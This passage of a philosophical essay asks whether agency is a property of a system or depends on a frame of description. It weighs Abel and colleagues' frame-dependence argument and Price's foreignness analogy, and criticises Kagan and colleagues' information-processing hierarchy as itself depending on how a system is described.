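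Calling the other choices "arbitrary" makes them sound more troubling than they are. A person and a person with a stick are two different systems, and there may be a fact about each. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on individuality alone. Their example of adaptivity involves two definitions of one word, and once we say which we mean, the fixed policy either meets it or doesn't. The zero reward is no problem for MacDermott and colleagues' measure, because the score is zero when every policy earns the same reward. However, preferring a goal because it predicts well is also a choice that needs a reason, and several goals may predict equally well because of the problem of grain.

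Abel and colleagues show that some systems count as agents in one plausible frame but not in another. It doesn't follow that this is true of every system. A bacterium swimming towards food may count as an agent in every reasonable frame, while a thermostat counts as one only in some. We could then call the bacterium an agent without mentioning a frame, just as we can say that two trains collided. To show that the bacterium is such a case, we would need to know which frames are reasonable, and Abel and colleagues leave that open.

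Price's comparison of causation with foreignness suggests an intermediate position. People on each side of a border call those on the other side foreigners, and neither group is wrong. Foreigners are real, and we can count them, but people who discover that the word also applies to them learn that being foreign is less objective than they had assumed. Price adds that creatures without tribes would have no use for the concept. Agency could be similar if whether something counts as an agent depends partly on what those describing it can predict and control.

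### Is agency a property of the system?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and so, they argue, no longer objective. Velocity is a counterexample to the general objection, since it depends on a frame of reference, yet a train's speed relative to a platform is a fact about the train and the platform. The objection is stronger against the claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. If all frames were equally good, calling something an agent would tell us very little until we knew which frame the speaker meant.

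Kagan and colleagues propose classifying systems instead by how they process information. Class I systems have no memory and pass on their input without changing its character. Class II systems have internal states but transform their input in a fixed way. In Class III systems, the transformation changes as a result of the system's earlier activity. They consider membership in Class III necessary but not sufficient for agency.

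This hierarchy also depends on how we describe the system. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats as an example of Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats as an example of Class II, although both kinds only switch fully on or off. Similarly, a neural network that learns belongs to Class III if we treat its connection strengths as part of the transformation, and to Class II if we treat them as part of its internal state.
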